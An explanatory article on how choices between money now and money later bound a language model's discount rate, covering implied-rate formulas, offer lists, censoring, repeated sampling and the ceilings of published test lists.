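# What bounded choices between immediate and delayed rewards can reveal about a language model's discount rate

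## How choices between money now and money later measure a discount rate

A discount rate is how fast a reward loses value to a chooser as the wait for it grows. Economists and psychologists estimate it in people by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same kind of choice to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical choice is between $100 now (the immediate option) and $110 in a year (the delayed option).

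Either answer limits the discount rate on one side only. A chooser who takes the $110 values money a year away at 100/110 (about 91%) or more of money today, which means a discount rate of 10% or less, expressed as an annual interest rate. A chooser who takes the $100 has a rate of 10% or more, but we can't tell how much more, since choosers with rates of 11% and 500% would both take the $100.

Measuring a model's discount rate matters because people now ask models for help with decisions that trade the present against the future. Blumberg (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of Americans said they had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40% had worked with a human adviser. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found that people who followed the recommendations of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would build larger savings buffers. Models also make some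 decisions themselves. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that someone who delegates to a model cannot spell out their preferences for every case in advance, so the model's default preferences determine the remaining choices. They measured attitudes to risk, but the same reasoning applies to choices between money now and money later.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that language models "don't actually want anything", but they still treat the models' outputs in structured tasks as choices from which one can infer an implicit preference. In that sense, a model's discount rate summarizes how its choices respond to amounts and delays.

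The method is old. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024), a survey of how researchers measure discounting in people, traces the standard economic model to Samuelson in 1937, its main rival in psychology to Mazur in 1987, and the ordered list of choices to Coller and Williams in 1999. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) was an early test of the method on language models, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) followed with a version adapted from psychology.

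### The implied rate of an offer

Under exponential discounting, Samuelson's model, a reward loses the same proportion of its value in every period of delay. An amount A that arrives after T years has a value today of

V = A·exp(−rT)

where r is the discount rate. Now take an offer of S immediately or X after T years. The chooser is indifferent when the two are worth the same today, that is, when S = X·exp(−rT). Dividing by X and taking logarithms gives

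r = ln(X/S)/T

An offer's implied rate is the discount rate at which its two options are worth the same. For $100 now or $110 in a year, it is ln(1.10)/1 = 0.0953, or 9.53% a year. A chooser with a lower discount rate takes the $110, and one with a higher rate takes the $100.

Psychologists mostly use hyperbolic discounting, in which the value today is

V = A/(1 + kD)

with D the delay, usually in days, and k the discount rate. Setting S = X/(1 + kD) and solving gives

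k = (X/S − 1)/D

which for the same offer is 0.10/365, or 0.000274 per day.

The two models differ in how the discount rate changes with delay. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) expresses both as one rule, in which the chooser takes the later reward when the ratio X/S exceeds the exponential of the discount rate summed over the delay. A constant rate gives exponential discounting, and a rate that declines with delay gives hyperbolic discounting. For the formula above, the rate at delay D is k/(1 + kD), which falls from k as D grows. A hyperbolic chooser can therefore prefer the larger, later reward while both are far off and then switch to the smaller one as it comes close, whereas the passage of time alone never reverses an exponential chooser's preference.

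It also means that a value of k has no single annual equivalent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a k of about 0.013 per day for the control group in a well-known study of heroin users. That k discounts as steeply as an exponential rate of 454% a year over a delay of one week, but 175% a year over a delay of one year. To compare a study that reports k with one that reports r, a reader has to pick a delay first.

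Both formulas also treat $200 as worth exactly twice as much as $100. Cheung gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. That person may dislike waiting, or may get little out of a second apple, and a formula that ignores the second possibility will overstate their impatience. Economists have not agreed on how large the correction should be. The relationship between money and satisfaction is quite curved when estimated from choices about risk, and correcting for that curve lowers the measured discount rate substantially. The relationship is nearly straight when estimated from choices over time, so the correction barely changes the rate.

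### Converting between units

Studies report discount rates in different units, which can make the rates look further apart than they are. Here is the same offer in five of those units.

| Unit | Formula | $100 now or $110 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously compounded, per year | ln(X/S)/T | 9.53% |
| Compounded once a year | (X/S)^(1/T) − 1 | 10.00% |
| Continuously compounded, per day | ln(X/S)/(365T) | 0.0261% |
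| Hyperbolic k, per day | (X/S − 1)/D | 0.000274 |
| Discount factor, per year | (S/X)^(1/T) | 0.909 |

The discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps after a one-year delay, so a patient chooser has a low discount rate and a high discount factor. *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice* (2011) states that, for exponential discounting in continuous time, the rate equals minus the natural logarithm of the factor. A factor of 0.909 therefore corresponds to a rate of about 0.095. Rates below are annual and continuously compounded unless otherwise stated.

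The choice of unit makes little difference at low rates but an enormous one at high rates. A standard test for people, the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, includes an item that offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a study of endoscopy patients that used nine of the questionnaire's items, gives that item a k of 0.00016 per day, or 5.7% a year. At the other extreme, the study lists an item offering $11 today or $30 in 7 days, with a k of about 0.25 per day, or roughly 5,200% a year with continuous compounding. The equivalent rate with annual compounding would turn one dollar into about 5 × 10²² dollars in a year.

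When the delay is short, even a small difference between two offers can imply a high annual discount rate. Someone who takes 19 cents now over 20 cents in four weeks gives up only one cent but reveals a discount rate of at least 67% a year.

### The offer list, the switch point and the bracket

One comparison gives one limit, so researchers use many. An offer list, which economists call a choice list, is an ordered set of comparisons that usually holds the dates and one of the amounts fixed and changes the other amount in steps. Suppose a researcher offers a model $100 now against five different amounts in a year, and gets these answers:

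| Delayed option, in one year | Implied rate, continuous | Implied rate, compounded once a year | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $102 | 1.98% | 2% | $100 now |
| $105 | 4.88% | 5% | $100 now |
| $110 | 9.53% | 10% | $100 now |
| $120 | 18.23% | 20% | $120 later |
| $140 | 33.65% | 40% | $140 later |

The switch point lies between the third row and the fourth. Refusing $110 implies that the model's discount rate is at least 9.53%, and accepting $120 implies that it is at most 18.23%. These two rates are the ends of the bracket. The other three rows are consistent with the bracket but do not narrow it. If the model had taken the $100 in all five rows, its choices would have set only a lower limit on the rate, which statisticians call a censored answer.

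The five answers fit every rate inside the bracket equally well, so researchers who need a single number often take a midpoint. The usual scoring of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire takes the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the two ends, which here is 13.2%. The ordinary average would be 13.9%. The difference comes only from the choice of convention and is not evidence about the model.

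A researcher can also hold the delayed amount fixed and vary the immediate one. Ross and colleagues set the delayed option at $1,000 and varied the immediate option between $1,000 and nothing, for delays from one month to 50 years. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fixes the later amount at $25, $55 or $85 and varies the amount offered to the model today. The arithmetic does not change, because only the ratio X/S and the delay enter the formulas. Offers that look quite different can therefore imply the same rate. In three of the questionnaire's items, the alternative to an immediate $19 is $25 after 53 days, the alternative to $40 is $55 after 62 days, and the alternative to $55 is $75 after 61 days. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* gives a k of about 0.006 per day for each, so a chooser who followed the hyperbolic formula exactly would treat the three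 almost alike.

The choices in the table are monotone, meaning that once the delayed reward is large enough for the model to choose it over the $100, the model also chooses every larger delayed reward. A real list of answers sometimes contains several switches between the two options. One remedy, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe for the original questionnaire, is to try a series of candidate rates, count how many of the answers each would have predicted, and keep the rate that predicts the most.

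### Putting the offers to a model

Most researchers put one comparison in each prompt. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $100 right now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain the choice. They asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options half the time to guard against position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Goli and Singh shuffled the order for the same reason and started a fresh conversation for every comparison so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

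The alternative is to show the whole list at once. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) had models return only the number, from 1 to 8, of the question at which they would first switch to the later payment. This takes one prompt instead of eight, but the format allows only one switch point, so it hides whether a model would have switched back and forth across separate prompts. The instruction also doesn't say what a model should answer if it would never switch.

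Repetition is necessary because a language model's output is partly random. The model assigns a score to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one token with probabilities that depend on those scores. Buchanan and Foster show that this procedure matches a standard economic model of noisy choice. If only two one-token answers are possible, and the score of the delayed option exceeds that of the immediate option by g, the probability of the delayed option is

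P = 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness. When g is zero the model picks each option half the time, whatever the temperature. A lower temperature makes the change from "now" to "later" more abrupt as the offers improve, but leaves its midpoint in place. That is a good reason to do as Ross and colleagues did: they drew 100 samples for each setting and put the switch point where the model chose each option 50% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues removed the randomness altogether by always taking the highest-scoring token, which makes every answer repeatable but hides how close the call was. Fish and colleagues worked from the whole curve instead. They compared the share of delayed choices at each amount with the sharp step that a perfectly consistent chooser would produce, and reported the rate whose step fitted best.

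The formula applies cleanly only when the model answers immediately. If the model writes its reasoning first, randomness affects every word, and the reasoning itself may change the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran one version where the model answered only "now" or "later" and another where it could write up to 200 tokens, and these are better treated as different tests.

The money in all these choices is hypothetical. Economists who study people usually pay out one of the choices, picked at random, to give participants a reason to answer truthfully, while psychologists generally accept imaginary sums. Cheung cites a 2022 meta-analysis that found no effect of hypothetical rewards on estimates of impatience. This supports using hypothetical rewards with people, who know what they would do with $100, but it is much weaker support for using them with a model, which receives no money on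 either date.

Experiments also differ in whose money is supposed to be at stake. Fish and colleagues told the model it was "making a choice for a user". Goli and Singh told it to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens, a made-up currency. They also wrote the model's first reply, in which it agreed to choose, because the models sometimes objected that an AI has no preferences. The default instruction in the experiments of Rios-Sialer and colleagues casts the model as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, and Mazyaki and colleagues tried a range of roles that included an AI assistant, a human being and a finance minister. A patient answer given for a user may reflect a judgement about what is good for a stranger, while in the other roles it may reflect an imitation of how a certain kind of person or official would choose. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled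 gambles differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. They did not run that comparison for delays, so a rate measured on a user's behalf may not equal the rate the same model would show in a role of its own.

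## What an unbroken run of immediate choices proves

Suppose a researcher offers a model a choice between $100 now and a larger amount in a year, raising the larger amount from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps, and the model takes the $100 all twenty times. Fish and colleagues used these amounts for their one-year comparison, but the answers here are hypothetical. If a few assumptions hold, these answers show that the model's discount rate is at least 18.2% a year, but they don't set an upper limit on it.

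### The lower bound

A chooser who turns down X in T years for S now values the delayed reward at S or less today:

X·exp(−rT) ≤ S

Dividing by X and taking logarithms gives −rT ≤ ln(S/X). Dividing by −T reverses the inequality:

r ≥ ln(X/S)/T

The right-hand side is the offer's implied rate. The sign is "at least" rather than "more than" because an indifferent chooser might take either option.

Every refusal in the list produces an inequality of this kind:

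| Refused offer, in one year | What the refusal implies |
|---|---|
| $101 | r ≥ 1.00% |
| $105 | r ≥ 4.88% |
| $110 | r ≥ 9.53% |
| $119 | r ≥ 17.40% |
| $120 | r ≥ 18.23% |

All of them have to hold at once, and any rate that satisfies the last row satisfies the others too. The strongest refused offer therefore sets the bound. Asking only about the $120 would have revealed just as much about this model, although the other nineteen questions would have located the switch point if there had been one. In this list the strongest offer is the largest. When the delays differ as well, it is the offer with the highest implied rate, which may not be the largest.

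A rate of at least 18.2% with continuous compounding is equivalent to a rate of at least 20% with annual compounding, or a hyperbolic k of at least 0.00055 per day. Because a higher discount rate means a lower discount factor, the model's discount factor is at most 0.833.

Economists reason the same way about people. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, had 500 German adults choose between €100 today and a larger sum in 12 months. The larger sum started at a return of 2.5% a year and rose by 2.5 percentage points with each row. To find the lower end of a person's bracket, they took the largest payment Z that the person had refused and solved

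100·(1 + δ/2)² = Z

where δ is an annual rate compounded twice a year. For the upper end they put the next payment in the list in place of Z. Someone who refuses even the last payment has no next payment, so the calculation gives a lower end and nothing else. The results showed a spike of such people in the most impatient category.

### When the model always waits

If the model takes the delayed option every time, the inequality runs the other way. Accepting X means that X·exp(−rT) is at least S, so

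r ≤ ln(X/S)/T

When a model chooses to wait, the smallest delayed reward it accepts sets the tightest upper bound on its discount rate. A model that will wait a year for $101 rather than take $100 now has a rate of at most 1.00%, so its willingness to wait for $120 adds no information.

This upper bound allows a rate of zero or even a negative rate, which would mean that the model prefers to get the same money later. If the researcher rules out negative rates, the rate of a model that always waits must lie between 0% and 1%, about as narrow a range as any switch in this list could give. There is no similar limit at the top, so a run of immediate choices leaves a much larger range of rates open than a run of delayed ones.

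### Conclusions that do not follow

The easiest mistake is to report the bound as the rate, and a scoring rule can do this without anyone intending it. Fish and colleagues search for the best-fitting rate only among candidates from 0% to 20%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and take the median if several fit equally well. If a model chooses the immediate reward all twenty times on the one-year list, every candidate from 18.3% to 20.0% fits perfectly, so the procedure would report 19.15%. If the candidates had run up to 60%, the same answers would have produced 39.15%. In both cases, the reliability score, which measures how well the choices match the reported rate, would be a perfect 1. The problem did not arise in their one-year results, where the least patient of the 16 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a rate of 12.0%.

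Refusing all twenty offers also does not show that the rate is infinite or that the model ignores the future. A chooser with a rate of 19% would refuse them all while still valuing $100 in a year at about $83 today. A model would have to refuse every possible amount to show that it gives the future no weight, and no list can include every amount. Refusing every offer on this list would not be unusual for a person. The median participant in the German experiment had a rate between 27.5% and 30%, so more than half would have refused everything on a list that stopped at €120.

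Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested a model on the 27 items in the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. For each item, they kept the immediate amount and the delay fixed and varied the delayed amount until the model changed its choice. If the model still refused a delayed amount 20 times the immediate one, they recorded "no boundary found" and took this to indicate "extreme present bias" on that item. "Extreme" is fair if the refusals reflect discounting. Turning down 20 times the money implies a rate of at least 935% a year if the delay is 117 days, and at least about 15,600% if it is 7 days.

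"Present bias" is harder to justify. As Cheung explains, the term means being more impatient about the present than about all later periods. To detect it, a researcher must offer the same pair of rewards twice, once with the smaller one available now and once with both pushed into the future, and see whether the choice changes. When the smaller reward is always available today, a chooser with a very high but constant discount rate gives the same answers as a present-biased one.

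Two models that refuse every delayed reward may still differ in how impatient they are. Dohmen and colleagues cite estimated discount rates of 35% to 55% a year for enlisted soldiers in the US military. Choosers with rates of 35% and 55% would give the same answers to all twenty questions.

An unbroken run of immediate choices still allows some comparisons between models. If a second model switches to the delayed reward between $110 and $111, its discount rate is at most 10.4%, so the first model, which refused every delayed reward, has a rate at least 7.8 percentage points higher. The lower bound on the first model's rate also rules out a rate of, say, 5% a year.

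### Censoring, missing data and truncation

It is easy to confuse a censored answer, such as a refusal of every offer, with two other kinds of incomplete data.

If the model declined to choose, or the software lost its answers, the data would be missing, leaving the researcher with no information about the model's discount rate. In *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates*, Fankhauser and Peled (2026) represent each unknown value by an interval that must contain it, and a missing value's interval covers the entire possible range. A model that takes the immediate reward over every delayed reward up to $120 has an interval that starts at 18.2% and goes up from there. That is less informative than an interval with both a lower and an upper bound, but much more informative than a missing value.

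Truncation removes a case from the data, while censoring keeps the case but hides its exact value. *Distorted correlations among censored data* illustrates the difference with graduate students. Their grades are censored because most of them get A grades, which do not separate the good students from the very best. Truncation occurs because rejected applicants have no graduate grades, so a study of enrolled students leaves them out.

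The distinction affects results. Suppose a researcher tests ten models. Seven switch somewhere in the list, with estimated discount rates of 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 12%, and the other three choose the immediate reward every time.

| What the researcher does with the three models | What the data say about the average rate |
|---|---|
| Records each as "18.2% or more" (censored) | At least 10.3% |
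| Records each as unknown (missing) | At least 4.8%, if no rate is negative |
| Leaves them out without saying so (truncated) | 6.9% |

Only the last row gives a single number, and it is the misleading one because the average leaves out the least patient models. A researcher may exclude a model simply because they cannot calculate its rate. Keeping the "no boundary found" label in the data avoids this problem, but averaging k over only the items where the model switched would bring it back.

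Replacing a range of possible discount rates with a single number can mislead even when the range has two ends. Fankhauser and Peled reanalyzed an earlier study that measured students' discount rates with a choice list and related them to finishing high school on time. When they used the midpoint of each student's range, students with higher rates were less likely to graduate on time, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.152 to −0.020. When they let each rate lie anywhere in its range, the confidence interval ran from −0.226 to 0.020, which includes zero. An unbroken run of immediate choices is even harder to reduce to one number, because its range has no upper end and therefore no midpoint.

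### What repeating the questions adds

Models answer partly at random, so a single answer can be unrepresentative. The analysis so far has treated each refusal as a fixed fact about the model. In one of 20 trials reported by Fish and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. A researcher who had asked only once and got that answer would have calculated a lower bound of 58.5% a year on its discount rate, even though the model took the $105 in the other 19 trials.

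Now suppose the model gets the $120 offer 20 times and takes the $100 every time. Let p be the chance that it takes the delayed option on any one try. If the tries are independent, the chance of 20 immediate answers in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

So 20 straight refusals would not rule out the model taking the $120 as often as one time in eight. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a simple expression for such cases that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the upper limit for 20 tries rises to 20.6%. A well-known shortcut, the "rule of three", puts the 95% limit at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse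 effects* reserves it for samples larger than 30, though for 20 tries it gives 15%, which is close to the exact limit.

There is always some chance that the model will choose the delayed reward, so the lower bound describes its usual choice, not every choice it might make. If the switch point is the amount at which the model picks each option half the time, 20 refusals of the delayed $120 are more than enough to show that $120 lies below it. Five would be enough, because an evenly split model would refuse five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

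More repetitions bring down the limit on p, but they do nothing to the range of possible discount rates:

| Immediate answers to the $120 offer | 95% upper limit on the chance of a delayed answer | Lower bound on the rate | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45.1% | 18.2% | None |
| 20 of 20 | 13.9% | 18.2% | None |
| 100 of 100 | 3.0% | 18.2% | None |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.3% | 18.2% | None |

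Repeating the question reduces the sampling uncertainty in the second column, but only a better delayed offer can change the censoring in the last column. A very low chance of a delayed answer hints that the switch point is some way above $120. How far above depends on how sharply the model's choices respond to money, which can't be determined from a run with no switches. Some statistical estimators rely on an assumption about that sensitivity instead.

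The number of tries in the formula is easy to overstate. Twenty offers repeated 20 times each can produce 400 immediate answers, but n is still 20, because only the answers to the strongest delayed offer count. The other 380 concern weaker offers that the model had more reason to refuse. Repetitions with the randomness switched off count as one try. Fish and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1 wherever the software allowed it, so their repetitions count as separate tries. But they reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. If a model has a strong position bias, its chance of giving a delayed answer differs between the two orders, and each order has only ten tries. Ten refusals out of ten put the upper limit on that chance at 25.9%.

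### What the bound assumes

The calculation takes four things for granted, and no amount of repetition tests them.

Inferring a discount rate from an unbroken run of immediate choices assumes that the model's choices are monotone, so that a model that refuses a delayed $120 would also refuse any smaller delayed amount and, if its discount rate is finite, would accept a large enough one. A run of refusals contains no switches, so it cannot contradict this assumption, and the evidence has to come from other tests. *Sparks of Rationality* estimated how the chance of choosing the later reward varies with the delay and with the premium for waiting. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show the monotone pattern that discounting predicts. Before interpreting a model's choices, Ross and colleagues checked whether it valued money less the longer the delay and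 whether it preferred some money to none.

The bound also assumes that value is proportional to money, which Dohmen and colleagues state as a condition of their formula. If value grew with the square root of the amount instead, refusing the $120 would imply a bound of only 9.1%, half the original.

Delivery has to be certain, or at least equally likely for both rewards. In the German experiment, a well-known survey company posted both payments as cheques. The only difference was that participants could cash one immediately and the other only after 12 months, so those who distrusted the organisers had little reason to distrust one payment more than the other. A prompt that offers "$100 right now" or "$120 in 1 year" has no such safeguard, and in the trial where Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down the $105, its explanation included the risk that the payer might default.

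Finally, an unbroken run of immediate choices is evidence about a model's discount rate only if the model uses the amounts. A model that picked the word "now" whatever the amounts were would also refuse every delayed reward, and we would learn nothing about its discount rate. Fish and colleagues partly checked for this. They told each model that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular annual interest rate, between 1% and 20%, and then offered amounts just above and just below the point of indifference. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so they can clearly use the amounts when the prompt supplies a rate. The check doesn't show whether a model that always takes the $100 is using the amounts when the prompt supplies no rate. Varying the offers until the model switches would test this more directly.

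## How the range of offers limits what a test can find

The highest implied rate in an offer list is its ceiling, and the lowest is its floor. Choices from the list can place a discount rate between the two, but they can't locate one outside them. If the list's largest delayed amount is M, then

ceiling = ln(M/S)/T

The implied rate is calculated by dividing by the delay, so the same premium implies a much higher rate over a short wait than over a long one. If a list of delayed offers ends at $105, against $100 now, the highest annual rate it can measure is 254% when the $105 arrives in a week, 58.5% when it arrives in a month, 4.9% in a year and 1.0% in five years. The dollar amounts alone therefore don't show the highest rate a list can measure.

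### Four lists with different ceilings

Fish and colleagues gave four lists, one for each delay, to 16 models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between May 2024 and November 2025. Together, the lists contain 240 comparisons with $100 now. Each model answered every comparison 20 times, for a total of 4,800 answers per model.

| Delay | Delayed amounts | Step | Offers | Floor | Ceiling |
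|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 | 50 | 1.2% | 58.5% |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 | 30 | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 | 20 | 1.0% | 18.2% |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 | 140 | 2.1% | 18.3% |

The five-year list has the largest top offer, at two and a half times the immediate amount, but its ceiling is less than a third of the one-month list's 58.5%, even though the best one-month offer adds only $5. To reach 58.5%, the six-month list would need a top offer of $134, the one-year list $180 and the five-year list $1,868. For a given ceiling r, the top offer has to be S·exp(rT), which grows exponentially with the delay T.

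The floors are low and close together. The five-year floor is the highest because that list starts at $111. A chooser with a rate of 1.5% would accept every offer on it, and the answers would show only that the rate is at most 2.1%. Some studies of people have had much higher floors. *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences Using Field Experiments* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in low-income neighbourhoods of Montreal that included questions about money for education and retirement. The lowest rate those questions could imply came from a choice between $100 in a week and $600 in seven years. That rate was about 29% a year with annual compounding, so someone with a rate of 10% would have chosen to wait every time.

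The limited range of offers also affected the check in which Fish and colleagues told each model what interest rate to apply. In seven of the 80 combinations of rate and delay, the list has no offers on one side of the point of indifference. At 19% or 20%, for example, the right answer to every question on the one-year and five-year lists is to take the immediate $100, so a model that ignored the stated rate and always took the $100 would score perfectly on those lists. The other 73 combinations have offers on both sides, so this hardly weakens the evidence from the models' high scores.

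### A second limit in the scoring

A limit on the scoring can censor a result even when the offers extend beyond that limit. In the best-fit scoring of Fish and colleagues, each candidate rate r predicts that the model switches from the $100 to the delayed option when the delayed amount reaches 100·exp(rT). Let f be the share of repetitions in which the model waits for a given amount. The prediction is wrong in a share f of repetitions if the amount is below the switch point, and in a share 1 − f if it is above. Moving the switch point up past an amount therefore changes the error at that amount from 1 − f to f, which improves the fit as long as f is less than one half. When f rises steadily with the amount, the best-fitting switch point is the amount at which the model picks each option half the time.

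The search for that step covers only candidate rates from 0% to 20%. On the one-month list, a rate of 20% puts the step at $101.68, and 34 of the 50 offers are larger than that. A chooser that refuses every offer up to $103.00 and accepts every offer from $103.10 up has a rate between 35.5% and 36.6%. The search would return 20.0%, the closest candidate, with a reliability score of about 0.72. The low score would also be misleading, because the choices are perfectly consistent.

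In the results by delay, Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a one-month rate of 24.8%, which is above the 20% search limit. The paper describes the 0% to 20% search in connection with the overall score, which fits a single rate to all four delays. The scores by delay must come from a search that went higher, but the paper does not give its upper limit. Under that wider search, the 19.15% calculated above for a model that refuses the whole one-year list would also be higher.

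### Most of the models were not censored

The overall scores run from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well below the 20% limit. The scores by delay are also inside the lists:

| Delay | Lowest score | Highest score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.1% (o4-mini) | 24.8% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 58.5% |
| 6 months | 3.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 12.4% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 28.0% |
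| 1 year | 3.3% (GPT-4.1) | 12.0% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 18.2% |
| 5 years | 3.9% (GPT-5 mini) | 12.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 18.3% |

The models mostly switched between the immediate and delayed rewards, and the lists were long enough to include the switch. A few of the scores are less certain because the models chose inconsistently, which a longer list would not fix. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a reliability of 0.68 on the five-year list, where a model that chose at random would get 0.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed between 0.74 and 0.79 at every delay.

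Gemini 3 Pro Preview's discount rates were 24.8% at one month (a switch at about $102.09), 12.4% at six months (about $106.40), 12.0% at one year (about $112.75) and 9.0% at five years (about $156.83). If the one-month list had stopped at the same maximum rate as the one-year list, it would have ended at $101.53, below the model's switch point, and the test would have shown only that the one-month rate was 18.2% or more.

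The model's overall score, 11.3%, is much closer to its long-delay rates than to its one-month rate, partly because of the lists' ranges. The scoring measures errors as a share of each list's length in dollars. At a rate of around 11%, one extra percentage point moves the step by 8 cents on the one-month list, or 1.7% of its length. On the five-year list it moves the step by $8.67, or 6.2%. A one-point misfit therefore produces an error more than three times as large at five years as at one month, and the one-month answers have the least influence on the overall score. Shortening or lengthening a list changes its weight, even if the model's answers stay the same.

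### Combining the delays

A model that refused every delayed offer in all four lists would produce four lower bounds, one for each delay. Under exponential discounting, a single rate has to satisfy all four, so the model's rate must be at least the highest bound, 58.5%. The other three lists don't narrow the estimate further. For example, a model with a rate of 58.5% values $250 in five years at $13.38 today, so it would choose $100 today instead.

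This draws a conclusion about five years from a question about one month, which is valid only under the exponential assumption. Without that assumption, a choice at one delay bounds only the discount factor for that delay, meaning the share of its value that a reward keeps over the wait. If the model refuses M after a delay T, the factor for T is at most S/M, but the refusal doesn't bound the factor for any other delay.

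The hyperbolic formula falls in between. It also has a single parameter, k, for all delays, and the one-month list again sets the strongest bound, 0.00164 per day. But a hyperbolic chooser discounts less steeply over long waits, so the bound loosens as the delay grows.

| Delay | Best refused offer | Highest discount factor, no assumption | If hyperbolic | If exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $105 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
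| 6 months | $115 | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.746 |
| 1 year | $120 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.557 |
| 5 years | $250 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.054 |

The same refusals imply that $100 in five years is worth at most $40, at most $25 or at most about $5, depending on which assumption the researcher makes. Only the $40 limit comes from the five-year answers alone. A reader who doesn't know the assumption could easily mistake the $5 limit for something the model's choices showed.

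Most people would accept a weaker assumption, that a reward never becomes more valuable by arriving later. This doesn't tighten any of the four bounds in the third column, because each is already lower than the one before, but it also limits the factor for delays that nobody tested. For example, the factor for three years can't be higher than 0.833, the bound for one year.

If a model switches on at least one list, the researcher can test the exponential assumption. Suppose a model refuses every delayed offer on the one-month list but switches at about $160 on the five-year list. Its one-month answers imply a rate of at least 58.5%, and its five-year answers imply a rate of about 9.4%. No constant rate fits both, so the researcher should report the delays separately rather than take the highest bound, which the five-year answers contradict.

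Gemini 3 Pro Preview shows a milder version of the same conflict, without any censoring. Its rates of 24.8% at one month and 9.0% at five years are hard to reconcile with a single discount rate. Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates could reflect an expected cost of waiting, separate from discounting.

### How unequal ceilings can look like a falling rate

A rate that falls as the delay grows is the signature of hyperbolic discounting. Lists with unequal ceilings can produce the same pattern from a chooser whose rate is constant, if the researcher uses top-coding, which means recording every answer above the ceiling as if it equalled the ceiling. Here is what top-coding would do to four exponential choosers on these lists, leaving aside the small error from the spacing of the offers:

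| True rate at every delay | Recorded, 1 month | Recorded, 6 months | Recorded, 1 year | Recorded, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 28.0% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| 80% | 58.5% | 28.0% | 18.2% | 18.3% |

The test records the 15% chooser's rate correctly because that rate is below every ceiling. The other three choosers appear to grow more patient as the delay lengthens, and the 80% chooser's recorded rates equal the four ceilings. Averaging over many models would not remove the error, because a few very impatient models in the sample would be enough to make the average recorded rate fall with delay.

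Floors can cause the opposite error. If a researcher records the floor as the discount rate whenever a chooser accepts a whole list, a chooser with a constant rate of 1.5% is recorded at 1.5% for the three shorter delays but at the 2.1% floor for five years, so it appears less patient about the distant future.

Tokarchuk and Gabriele (2010), in *Assessing elicitation task bias in time preference using experiments with artificial subjects*, studied a related problem by giving choice lists to computer-simulated subjects. They found that the measured discount rates depended heavily on how the lists were built. They observed hyperbolic discounting when they built the lists from nominal money amounts. Simulation suits this question because the researcher sets the subjects' behaviour, which is impossible with people and with language models.

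The ceilings can't explain the pattern in Gemini 3 Pro Preview's scores, because its rates at six months, one year and five years are all well below them. A simple check is to compare delays only over the range that all the lists cover, here 2.1% to 18.2%, and to treat any higher rate as "18.2% or more" at every delay. The model's one-month rate then becomes 18.2% or more, which is still above its rates of 12.4%, 12.0% and 9.0% at the longer delays. The 16 models don't share a general decline, however. The one-month score is the highest of the four for nine of them, but the five-year score is the highest for five others.

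A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the implied rates first and calculating the amounts from them. Harrison and colleagues describe Danish field experiments that did this with people, offering a choice between 3,000 kroner (about $450) and the same sum plus interest later, at annual rates from 2.5% to 50%, compounded quarterly. The ceiling was equivalent to 47.1% with continuous compounding, whether the wait was six months or three years. This required large payments, up to 12,333 kroner at the longest delay. Tests of language models use hypothetical money, so large payments cost nothing, although a very large sum may seem less believable.

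Harrison, Lau and Williams (2001) concluded that discount rates were constant over the horizons they tested, from six months to three years. Harrison and colleagues later tested waits from one month to two years and estimated an average rate of 23.8%. Rates for one-month waits were only about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the rest.

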